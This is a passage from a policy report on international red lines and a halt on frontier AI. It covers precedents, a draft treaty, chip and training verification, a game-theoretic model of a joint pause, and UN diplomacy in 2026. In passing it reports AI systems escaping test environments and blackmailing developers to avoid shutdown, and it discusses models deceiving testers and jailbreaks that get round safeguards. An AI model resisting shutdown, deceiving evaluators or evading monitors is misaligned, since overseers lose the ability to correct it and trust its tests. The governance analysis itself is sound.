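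### Narrow limits and whole fields

These cases seem to support a common argument for red lines, which is that lasting restraint usually limits one use or product and leaves the rest of the field alone. Biologists kept cloning genes after Asilomar, and doctors can still edit the cells of living patients. The Biological Weapons Convention is broader, but its negotiators deliberately left research out. The Baruch Plan, the one proposal to bring a whole technology under international control, failed.

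There are counterexamples outside the six. Scientists treated geoengineering research as taboo for decades, until the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo. Within two years, the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold. Nuclear power is harder for defenders of the claim to explain, because a large industry supported it. Italy banned nuclear power, and AI Impacts reports that safety rules made American plants about ten times more expensive to build. Because fewer plants were built, the industry also had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply.

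People can hold back a whole field, at least for a few decades or in some countries. But the examples of geoengineering and nuclear power don't carry over easily to AI. The geoengineering taboo worked in a small academic community whose members needed one another's approval, while AI research employs many thousands of people and pays them very well. Nuclear engineers learned by building plants for customers, but an AI company can learn a lot from models it never releases.

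How narrow a limit looks also depends on how it is described. The ban on CFCs ended the CFC business but affected only a small part of the refrigeration business. A halt on frontier AI would stop all work by the teams training new models, but hospitals, factories and offices could keep using the models they have. It is more useful to ask whether a limit took away what people in the field most wanted, and the successful limits mostly did not. Molecular biologists wanted to clone genes, and Asilomar let them do so with better equipment, whereas a halt would stop frontier companies from building what they exist to build.

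The same history should also worry supporters of red lines, because a limit can last without achieving much. The 1963 treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but the arms race continued with underground tests. Governments may have kept the promise on blinding lasers for thirty years partly because they never much wanted the weapons. A red line on AI that doesn't require anyone to give up something they want will probably be easy to agree on, but it may have little effect on the most serious risks.

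### How far AI resembles the older technologies

Some researchers think comparing AI to nuclear weapons is misleading. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, object that AI is useful almost everywhere, while nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, add that inspectors can separate civilian from military nuclear work fairly well, because a power station can run without bomb-grade uranium. AI has no such dividing line, since a model that helps chemists design medicines might also help someone make a nerve agent.

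This is a strong objection to any rule that tries to separate peaceful from dangerous AI by purpose. It is weaker against a halt on frontier development, which would stop the most capable models whatever their purpose, and so would also prevent their good uses.

Horowitz and Kahn also argue that even one crude nuclear bomb suddenly transforms a country's power, while AI brings advantages gradually, so a country could gain something from every small step past an agreed limit. They allow that superintelligence might be different if it gave its creator a lasting lead. But most supporters of a halt want to prevent superintelligence in particular, so the comparison with the bomb may fit their main concern better than it fits AI in general.

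Who owns a technology also affects how governments can restrain it. Governments ran the nuclear and biological weapons programmes, so President Nixon could close the American biological one by announcement. Klyman and Piliero note that companies built 51 notable AI models in 2023, while governments built two. Governments cannot stop these companies by cutting off research grants, as the NIH could have done to biologists. But they can pass laws, and the phase-out of CFCs shows that an international agreement can bind private manufacturers.

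Nuclear material is hard to make and impossible to copy, but anyone with a model's weights can copy them easily. Klyman and Piliero add that users can often remove a model's safeguards with a little extra training. The ease of copying makes AI most like recombinant DNA, because the scientists of 1974 also feared something that could multiply after it escaped. They responded in part by weakening the bacteria so that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. AI developers have no equally dependable way to make stolen weights useless.

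Chips are the best point of comparison with nuclear technology. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) proposes limiting the spread of advanced chips much as governments limit the spread of nuclear weapons. A single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the best chips and depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Horowitz and Kahn reply that smugglers already get round the controls, that better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs, and that China will eventually learn to make its own.

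All three points are right about the long run, but they don't rule out control for several years. As long as China cannot make comparable chips, a limit on frontier training is backed by a physical bottleneck, which the Biological Weapons Convention never had. Chip controls help much less once somebody has trained a dangerous model, because running a copy takes far less computing power than training the original.

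The sceptics therefore prefer other precedents. Horowitz and Kahn recommend standards for particular uses, like those for aviation and medicines. Klyman and Piliero favour limits on behaviour, which they expect to last longer as technology changes. Their examples include a 1972 agreement between the American and Soviet navies to avoid dangerous manoeuvres at sea, and a 2015 promise by Presidents Obama and Xi not to steal commercial secrets by hacking.

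The naval agreement has lasted for half a century, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the hacking promise. A navy can see a ship that comes too close, but the victims of a hack may never learn who did it. Rules about use also come too late for dangers that arise during development. For instance, a standard for hospitals or airlines would not have covered the Hugging Face break-in.

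## How a halt would be checked, enforced and kept up

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty for a halt in fifteen articles. It comes from MIRI, the institute behind Barnett and Scher's proposed moratorium. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will to sign it does not exist yet, but the draft shows which parts of a halt countries could check with present tools and which depend on tools nobody has built.

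### The draft agreement

The United States and China would join first and run the agreement through an Executive Council, where each would have a veto. Together they have most of the AI hardware. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. Other countries would still have to join. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China paused, developers elsewhere would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

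Those countries would have a reason to join, since only members could own large numbers of AI chips or buy the machines that make them. Taiwan makes most of the chips but belongs to few treaties. It would accept inspections under a side arrangement, as it already does for its nuclear plants.

The limits on training are measured in FLOP, the arithmetic operations that a computer performs. The limits on hardware are measured in chips, with one H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, as the unit.

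| Activity | Size | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Training an existing model further | Above 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Training of either kind | From 10²² FLOP up to those ceilings | Needs advance approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Training of either kind | Below 10²² FLOP | Free |
| Keeping a cluster of chips | More than 16 H100s or the equivalent | Only at a declared site, under monitoring |

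The upper limit is low. DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model of its time, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious limit because nobody can reliably predict, before training a model, what it will be able to do. Companies could keep selling their existing models, and the agreement's technical staff could exempt safe projects such as medical software and self-driving cars.

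Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many. Someone with an unmonitored cluster of that size could reach the lower limit of 10²² operations unnoticed in about a week, but would need about two years to reach the upper limit of 10²⁴.

Limits on hardware alone would not stop progress, because researchers keep finding ways to get better results from the same chips. The draft therefore bans research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts work on better AI chips and on methods for training one model across many small, scattered clusters. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, could continue.

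Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to accept all this at once. They outline a gradual route that starts with joint declarations and a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. The two governments would then open secure channels between officials and warn each other of large training runs. They would adopt binding limits only after negotiating them and testing ways to check compliance. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September would be an early step.

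Once the limits took effect, inspectors would start with the largest sites. They would monitor clusters of more than 10,000 H100s from the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the rest within two years. (The treaty text allows only 120 days for all of them, so negotiators would have to settle on one timetable.)

A member that suspected cheating could demand an explanation within five days and ask for an inspection at 24 hours' notice. If the council found a violation, it could order more monitoring, make the country give up chips or call for sanctions. Members could also impose visa bans and appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, the draft allows "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. A country could take these on its own, but it would have to say publicly what it was targeting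 and stop once the danger had passed. The other members would promise not to retaliate.

The veto leaves a serious gap in this scheme. An inspection needs the consent of every council member, so the United States and China could each block inspections on their own soil. The draft borrows the idea of short-notice inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but that treaty gives the inspected country no right to refuse, as Scher (2026) points out in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*. No country has yet demanded such an inspection under the treaty. The veto would also prevent the council from sanctioning either of its founders. If one of them cheated, the other would have to find out by spying and then act alone.

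The agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions when alignment research has a record of success over several years and experts agree that its methods would work on superintelligence. They would also want strong controls on misuse, and a single cautious project that the whole world could monitor. These conditions are much vaguer than the limits on training. Either founder could prolong the halt indefinitely, because any relaxation needs the consent of both.

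A member that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and remove or disable its large clusters and chipmaking machines. North Korea's exit from the Non-Proliferation Treaty suggests that a determined government would ignore such a rule. Scher and colleagues therefore mention stronger options, such as switches that let each country permanently shut down the other's chips.

### What inspectors could see

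Chips are the best place to start checking a halt because they are hard to make and few companies are involved in making them. TSMC and ASML each dominate one step of production, and two or three companies make nearly all the specialised memory that AI chips need. Nvidia's designs account for just over 60% of the world's AI computing power, according to the research group Epoch AI, and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest. Inspectors at a small number of factories could count most new chips as they were made, though China is building its own supply chain.

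Finding the chips companies have already bought would take more work. Governments could require owners to report them and compare the reports with sales records. Satellites can spot a site with more than 10,000 H100s by its size, heat and electrical substations. A hundred thousand H100s draw about 70 megawatts before cooling, so inspectors might also visit aluminium smelters and other heavy users of electricity to check that nobody had converted them into data centres. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether governments could find clusters of 1,000 chips, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

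Smuggled chips are a particular worry. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China already. By their figures, 100,000 H100s working together would reach the 10²⁴ limit in under three hours and could finish a training run 100 times larger in about 12 days. It would not be enough for inspectors to find most of the chips if the rest were in one place.

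Inspectors must also know what the chips are doing, because the same chips can run an old model or train a new one. One promising method relies on the fact that chips exchange much more data when training a model than when answering questions. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a group of 128 chips with fast links to one another but only a slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry the model's answers but not the data for a large training run shared with other groups. Inspectors would need access to the building but would not have to read any code.

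They could also rerun a sample of a data centre's declared work to check that the owner had described it honestly. Both countries would have to trust the computers used for this, and nobody has built such computers yet.

The least intrusive option would be a secure processor attached to each chip, which would record what the chip did and destroy itself if anyone tampered with it. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on such devices and expected robust ones to take another two to five years. Until then, inspectors would have to be stationed at the data centres, as American inspectors are at every nuclear power plant.

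### Why research is harder to check

A new research idea may need only a few people and a small computer, whereas a large data centre needs a building, a power line and thousands of chips. Scher cites work by Peter Barnett, another of the treaty's drafters, who found that developers had used less computing power than eight H100s provide to develop about half of the new methods in DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3. The draft treaty would leave clusters twice that size unmonitored.

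Inspectors would have a better chance of catching secret research in its later stages. Many ideas that succeed in a small experiment fail in a large one, so a secret team would eventually need more chips. The number of people to monitor is also manageable. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top companies employ about 5,000 technical staff and only a few hundred people are critical to frontier development.

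Governments could interview these people and reward whistleblowers. The US financial regulator already pays informants 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Most researchers would obey the law. Scher guesses that a ban would cut frontier research to 1 to 10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative.

These measures become less effective as AI takes over AI research. A secret project would then need chips and a copy of a capable model, but hardly any people who might reveal it. Scher and colleagues wrote in their 2025 draft that existing models did not obviously seem able to advance AI much by themselves. That is no longer a safe assumption, since Amodei attributes the faster progress since summer 2026 mainly to AI's growing ability to build its successors.

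A halt that began now would have to control what existing models do, as well as which new ones companies train. Software would have to screen the questions and answers on almost every AI chip for forbidden research, and inspectors would have to check that it was doing so. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, because nobody could screen the models running there.

| Method | What it would reveal | Readiness |
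|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power records | Large data centres | Ready |
| Resident inspectors, cameras and sales records | Missing or relocated chips | Ready, if countries allow access |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and spying | Secret projects | Ready |
| Slow links between groups of chips | Large training runs | Needs minor changes to existing equipment |
| AI that reviews companies' code | Forbidden research | Similar tools exist, but cheats might fool them |
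| Secure processors attached to chips | What each chip is doing | Needs years of development |
| Proof of what data a model learned from | Forbidden improvements in data | Needs more research |
| Tests that rule out skill at AI research | Models that are unsafe to leave running | No reliable method |

Scher and Thiergart conclude that countries could probably verify many AI agreements even at short notice, if they let inspectors in to make up for missing verification technology. That conclusion is reasonable for large training runs. Verifying a ban on research would depend much more on spies and informants, and Scher remains uncertain how well countries could do it.

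### What wears a halt down

Better algorithms are one reason a halt would weaken over time. In recent years, the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by two-thirds each year. If that continued during a halt, the 16-chip limit would have to fall to about five chips after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. Inspectors would soon have to monitor ordinary home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

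This is their main reason for restricting research. If research fell to 10% of its former level, as Scher guesses, and progress slowed in proportion, a threefold improvement would take ten years instead of one. But progress can come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computing power needed by a factor of about seven, and inspectors might have little warning of another invention like it.

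Chips also accumulate, and Epoch AI finds that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. That is slower than the roughly sixfold growth of 2023, but the amount added still doubles every nine months. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for November reports that total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, while the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold. The growth in agent capacity matters more for secret research, because a hidden project would use agents to do the work.

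The same growth could make the end of a halt dangerous. If the stock of chips kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it would be about 18 times larger after three years. Developers could then train far larger models than any before the halt, and abilities that would otherwise have appeared over several years might arrive within months. The stock would probably grow less than this, because a halt would likely reduce demand for new chips. The draft treaty would let the council cap annual chip production while still allowing owners to replace old chips and expand modestly.

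### Gan's model of a joint pause

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to work out how long two rivals would keep to a joint pause. Gan imagines a leader that has just built AI that can automate machine-learning engineering, and a follower six months behind.

The follower advances by doing its own research and by copying the leader, which economists call diffusion. Copying closes about 11% of the gap each month, so it contributes less and less as the gap narrows. If the leader alone stops, and the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, the follower catches up after

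T = L × (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

months. Here L is the leader's original lead in months, and u is the ratio of copied progress to the follower's own progress when the leader stops. If copying supplies four-fifths of the follower's progress, u is 4 and a six-month lead lasts about 12 months. A leader could then stop for twice as long as its lead suggests.

If both countries stop, the gap between them stays the same, but their stocks of chips keep growing. Gan assumes these stocks double every six months. A follower that secretly resumed work past the agreed limit (a "breakout") would reach the leader's level in 12 months if it cheated at the beginning of the pause, but in only 5.7 months if it waited two years. The leader has to discover the breakout and resume its own work within that time.

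Gan then gives each country a payoff for every outcome:

| Outcome for one country | Payoff |
|---|---|
| It cheats and the rival does not respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both countries pause | 2.5 |
| Both countries race | 1.0 |
| It pauses while the rival advances | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, the halt is a prisoner's dilemma. Monitoring creates a risk that a side that cheats will be caught. Its rival would then resume work, since racing is worth more to the rival than waiting, and the cheating side would get 1.0 instead of 3.2. It would get 2.5 by keeping to the halt, so cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of getting away with it falls to (2.5 − 1.0) / (3.2 − 1.0), or about 68%.

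Let m be the rate at which monitoring would expose a cheat, in discoveries per month, and w the months available to respond. The chance that a cheat goes undiscovered throughout that time is e^(−mw), so deterrence requires m to be at least 0.383 / w. If w halves, the countries need twice as much monitoring.

Gan argues that countries can cooperate only if enough monitoring to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains by cooperating. In his units, monitoring costs each country 27m, and pausing together is worth 1.5 more than racing. With these numbers, the countries need at least 6.9 months to respond.

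| Months into the pause | Months available to respond | Cost of enough monitoring | Most a country would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.5 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.5 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 1.5 |

In this example, the agreement can hold until month 18.9. If it also commits the follower to match the leader's safety research, and inspectors can verify this, it can hold until month 25.5, because a safer pause is worth more to both countries. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8, even without the safety commitment. That is the latest date possible in the example, because the planned pause lasts 36 months and a follower that began cheating later would not catch up before it ended. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement can't start.

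### How far to trust the dates

Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration and took the follower's lag and catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's estimates, so these dates are not forecasts. Small changes in the assumptions can move the dates a great deal. For example, if the leader needs two months to restart its work, the agreement holds only until month 10.9.

How similar the two countries are matters even more. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, too quickly for any agreement at the baseline monitoring cost. In this model, the current American advantage in chips therefore makes a joint pause easier to sustain, provided the United States is willing to pause while ahead.

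Gan also assumes that the stock of chips doubles every six months, while Epoch AI's figure for the world's stock is about nine. If two countries are equal and a cheat needs a 12-month lead to gain a decisive advantage, the agreement ends at month 12.4 under his formula. With a nine-month doubling time, it ends at about month 17. But Anthropic's spending on computing power is growing fourfold a year, which matches Gan's assumption, so he may be right about the leading companies.

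The payoffs are also based on a lower risk of catastrophe than Gan's own simulation of the two countries, in which racing from the start has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. At that level of risk, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart the race, so its threat to respond isn't believable. The threat becomes believable only after six months of safety research, and the agreement can hold from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

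Even where deterrence works, it may not satisfy anyone who fears extinction. With the minimum monitoring needed to deter cheating, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Reducing that chance to 10% at the start of the pause would take about six times as much monitoring and cost 5.2, more than three times what either country gains by cooperating.

The most useful lesson for treaty design is to limit the growth of computing power. In Gan's model, this growth shortens the time to respond as the pause goes on. He treats it as beyond the countries' control, but the draft treaty's cap on chip production would slow it. Scher and colleagues also considered dismantling existing chips and factories, after which a country might need a decade or more to break out. In Gan's model, having ten years to respond would reduce the monitoring needed to a tenth of its starting level. Scher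 and colleagues decided, however, that the longer warning was not clearly worth losing the chips' benefits.

The benefit of a pause depends on what happens afterwards. Gan finds that a two-year joint pause reduces the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 7% if the first country to finish can end the danger from the other. If each country continues until it has finished, the pause reduces the chance only from 99% to 79%. A halt that ended with both countries racing again would lose much of its benefit, which supports the draft's preference for one shared project at the end.

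### Surveillance and concentrated power

A halt strict enough to work would give governments new powers over researchers and everyone who uses AI. Scher's 28 possible methods include lie detectors, monitoring software on researchers' computers, and workplaces that ban phones. American and Chinese officials would interview scientists in each other's countries, and software would screen what ordinary people ask chatbots. Scher acknowledges that governments could use some of these methods for political repression.

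He prefers whistleblowing, which intrudes on few people, and automatic checks that alert an inspector only if they find something suspicious. Scher and colleagues add that continuing on the current path carries a greater risk of tyranny. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, they think one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in history.

The comparison has some force, but the surveillance is much more certain than the takeover by a few people. The surveillance would begin as soon as the halt did, whereas the takeover would happen only if someone built superintelligence and managed to control it. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could control it soon. Their argument is therefore a stronger reason to accept limited monitoring of large data centres than to accept everything on their list.

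The treaty would also shift power between countries, because the United States and China could amend it without a vote of the other members, which could only make recommendations. Scher and colleagues defend the small council on the grounds that AI changes too quickly for a large one, and would let the council admit more countries. India or France might still object to a permanent limit on its AI industry that only its two largest competitors could change.

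### Force, and countries that stay out

Enforcement could start a war. Under the draft, countries would agree not to treat a limited strike on their data centres as a provocation, but a nuclear power would probably treat it as one even if it had signed. Scher and colleagues reply that strikes would come only after diplomacy had failed, and that stating the rules in advance makes miscalculation less likely. They could also cite Katzke and Futerman's argument that an AI race may lead to war too.

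Countries that never joined would face the same threat without having agreed to it. Export controls would deny them new chips, and members could also cut off their rented computing power. This would probably hold back most countries for years, but it would work less well against a government with a large stock of smuggled chips, or if better algorithms meant that a small one was enough.

The milder threat that the United States and China could make against each other is to resume development if the other cheats, as in Gan's model. But a government that believed a race would kill everyone would not want to restart one, and its rival would know that. The more seriously leaders take the danger, the less they can rely on this threat, and the more they need a way to stop a cheating rival without joining the race. This helps explain why a treaty written by people who fear extinction permits sabotage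 and military strikes.

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief, propose using that threat without a halt. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) they argue that a country seeking AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks, and could eventually bomb data centres. They call the resulting standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

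The large advantage of their plan over a treaty is that no country has to sign anything or admit inspectors. It would also let ordinary AI development continue, so it is closer to a red line that rivals back with force than to a halt. But it depends on each country seeing how close the other is to superintelligence. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack that everyone can see, whereas this threat has to stop a rival before it finishes a project that may be hidden inside its ordinary AI companies.

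A country that relied on sabotage to stop dangerous AI projects might attack a harmless one or act too late against a dangerous one. It would have less time to decide if AI sped up its own development, and a project spread across many sites would be harder to destroy. Inspections would make both mistakes less likely, so even this country could use much of the monitoring in the draft treaty.

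## What makes a red line workable

To check a halt, inspectors would mostly count chips and look for large training runs. Most red lines would be harder to check, because inspectors would have to find out what an AI system does, what it could do, or what people have connected it to.

### Four kinds of red line

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* mixes what a system does with what it is able to do in its list of behaviours. Separating these and adding two more categories gives four kinds of red line: limits on what a system does, what it is able to do, how people use it, and what results from it.

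| Kind | Example | Who must obey | What someone has to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | No AI decides to launch a nuclear weapon | Governments and their armed forces | How people have set up the launch system and who gives the order |
| Behaviour | No AI copies itself without permission | Developers and whoever runs the system | What the system does in a very wide range of situations |
| Capability | No AI can give real help with a biological weapon | Developers | The most the system could do with its safeguards off |
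| Outcome | Nobody loses control of an AI system | Everyone | Whether people can still stop the system |

Checking compliance with a red line on how AI is used doesn't require testing the model. A ban on connecting AI to nuclear launch systems, for example, would cover any model wired to a missile, however crude or capable. But inspectors would need access to the launch systems, and no nuclear power will readily show a rival how its own works.

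The same activity can fall under a use line or a behavioural one. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, gives surveillance as an example. A use line would forbid people to watch public spaces with AI, while a behavioural line would require the system itself to refuse to carry out surveillance. An AI agent under a behavioural line would not track the neighbours' movements even if its owner asked.

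A capability line applies before anyone makes a dangerous request. A model that refuses every question about weapons stays within a behavioural line, but a user who trains away the refusals can still extract the underlying knowledge. Testers also need a baseline, since a model's help counts as "real" only if it gets someone further than a textbook and a search engine would.

To make "no loss of control" a workable red line, governments would have to translate it into limits on behaviours and capabilities, such as a ban on systems that resist being shut down. Almost any government would agree to the phrase as it stands, because it requires nothing specific of anyone. It is also useless as a trigger, since by the time somebody detects a breach, it may be too late for anyone to respond.

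### Four tests of a good line

A workable line has to be clear, checkable before harm occurs, acceptable to rivals, and tied to a stated response.

To make a red line clear, the OECD essay suggests marking one boundary where a behaviour is definitely acceptable and another where it is definitely not, then using case studies to shrink the grey area between them. This can take a lot of work for a behaviour like "power-seeking", because an AI system might gather computing power to escape its developer or simply to finish a job for its user. The essay's tighter definition, an action that leaves the system much more able to achieve goals in future, would still cover an agent that rented a faster computer to do what its user wanted.

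Checking before harm occurs requires developers to show that a system will stay within the line. Ordinary testing can't show this very well. If a system crosses the line in a share p of its runs, the chance that n tests all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Ten thousand clean tests therefore allow a developer to say, with 95% confidence, only that the system crosses the line less than once in about 3,300 runs. At a million runs a day, it could still cross the line about 300 times a day. Showing that it would do so less than once a year at that rate of use would take more than a billion clean tests.

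Even that holds only if the tests resemble real use. People search hard for "jailbreaks", prompts that get round a model's safeguards, so a violation that almost never happens by chance may happen whenever someone wants it to.

*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* compares proving compliance with a red line to the requirements for nuclear power, where an operator must prove that failure is very unlikely before switching on a plant. Regulators set the standard according to how much safety the public needs, even if nobody yet knows how to meet it. The essay says developers of today's language models "probably" cannot prove compliance with a red line. If so, requiring strict proof would keep many current products off the market, making it much harder to get rivals to agree.

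Rivals will also ask which of them a red line would restrict first. A limit on capability set slightly below the best American model would restrict only American companies. One set slightly above it would let Chinese companies catch up before it restricted either side. The American government would probably object to both. Red lines on use mostly avoid this problem, which helps explain why the understandings between the United States and China so far concern human control of weapons.

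The response to a crossed red line should specify who acts, what they stop, and what must be true before work resumes. In 2021 all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a recommendation against using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. The recommendation is not binding and carries no penalty, so a government that ignores it risks little more than criticism.

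### The Beijing statement and the Global Call

In March 2024 Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao were among those who signed the resulting statement, which proposed five red lines:

- **Replication and improvement.** No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance.
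- **Power-seeking.** No system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
- **Weapons.** No system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction.
- **Cyberattacks.** No system should be able to carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own.
- **Deception.** No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other lines.

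The ban on deception protects the other red lines, because a system that could reliably fool its testers would make the tests for those lines worthless. The signatories spoke only for themselves, so the statement was not binding. But it showed that experts from both countries could agree on red lines for AI capabilities, which their governments have not done.

The Global Call took the idea to governments. The journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa announced it at the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2025, with the support of more than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations, according to the launch statement, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). By mid-2026 it had the support of more than 300 individuals and 90 organisations, including OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the Chinese AI developer Z.ai, and PauseAI,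 which campaigns for a pause. The text asks for "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026 and says that these must be operational, "with robust enforcement mechanisms".

The organisers did not fix a list of red lines, which probably made that range of support possible. A company that sells coding agents and a group that wants frontier training to stop can both favour red lines if neither has to say which ones. But their signatures are therefore weak evidence of what they would accept in a treaty.

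To make progress on the content of red lines, the organisers held six workshops in five countries with diplomats, researchers and company staff. The same six subjects came up at every one: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation, and children's safety. This is better evidence of agreement on which subjects matter than of the potential agreement the organisers see on what is unacceptable, because two governments can both worry about cyberattacks and still want to keep their own AI hacking tools.

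The organisers' timetable was also more modest than the Call's text, which set the end of 2026 as the deadline for having an agreement in operation. By then, the organisers hoped only for a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations, or a statement by willing countries opening talks on a treaty.

### What governments asked for and agreed to in 2026

The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. In *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, António Guterres made red lines the second of his four priorities. He used the term mainly for human rights and for decisions in courts, hospitals and policing, where "machines can inform, but humans must decide". He also wanted international law to ban weapons that choose and kill their targets without human control. These red lines all limit how AI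 is used. For the most advanced models, he asked for "common baselines" and shared testing methods, but didn't name anything the models must never be able to do.

Campaigners wanted the meeting to go further. Global Partners Digital (2026), a human rights group, asked its co-chairs to include red lines in the official outcome. CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* lists specific bans that other groups proposed, including bans on social scoring, manipulative design, and AI that makes chemical, biological or nuclear threats worse.

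CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that the co-chairs' summary drew on a meeting of more than 3,000 people and delegations from 163 countries. *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a digest from the UN's digital technology office (ODET), lists four areas in which the co-chairs saw agreement emerging, none of them a red line: AI's promise, the gap between rich and poor countries, human rights and child protection, and the need for cooperation.

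This is partly because most governments had other priorities. In written submissions before the meeting, governments were the only group to put building up countries' own AI capacity first, according to ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. A country with no frontier developer has little to stop and is far behind, so it may see a limit on advanced AI as another rule that protects whoever is already ahead, unless the limit comes with access to computing power.

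On 7 September, Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, asked the countries that host AI companies, and those in their supply chains, to "come together around agreed red lines" (quoted in Prothom Alo's *AI could pose 'existential risk to humanity'*). He also asked for independent verification. Including the supply chain makes sense because it would bring in Taiwan and the Netherlands, whose companies could withhold chips or the machines that make them.

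Türk also said AI that escapes its testing environment, or blackmails its developers to avoid being turned off, "is AI that is too powerful". Stanciuc (2026), in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, observed that this read like a description of the previous six months, which included the Hugging Face break-in. The test is clear, but a model fails it only after doing something dangerous, and Türk did not say what should happen then.

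Two weeks later, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of Finland published. It calls for compulsory testing before release and asks UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". This comes closer to a working red line than anything from Geneva because it links a measurement to a response. But the response is a meeting, the call does not give values for the thresholds, and neither the United States nor China signed it.

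At the General Assembly that week, Guterres called for "responsible pacing", while Trump said of AI, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in" (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). The day after Trump's speech, Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face briefed the Security Council and asked for common testing standards and better incident disclosure. In *Statement* (2026), Aguirre responded for the Future of Life Institute that the urgency required more practical measures, including a halt to the most dangerous capabilities.

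Some of the same leaders moved towards shared testing in November. Canada, France, Norway, Finland, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) with ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, including for loss of control, and agreed to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format. A shared way of measuring would make red lines easier to write later, because governments cannot agree on a limit if each measures it differently.

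On 23 November Guterres asked UN members to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight, Xinhua reported from a summit in Barbados (*Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that only humans should decide to use nuclear weapons, and repeated his call for a binding agreement on autonomous weapons (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). He was still asking for negotiations on that agreement to begin, although autonomous weapons are among the oldest subjects on the list.

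The Global Call will almost certainly miss its deadline. None of the year's declarations contains a binding limit with verification and enforcement, and the UN's schedule already extends past December. The next *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the United Nations, and Guterres's framework would be due in late November of that year.

### One line in full: no self-replication

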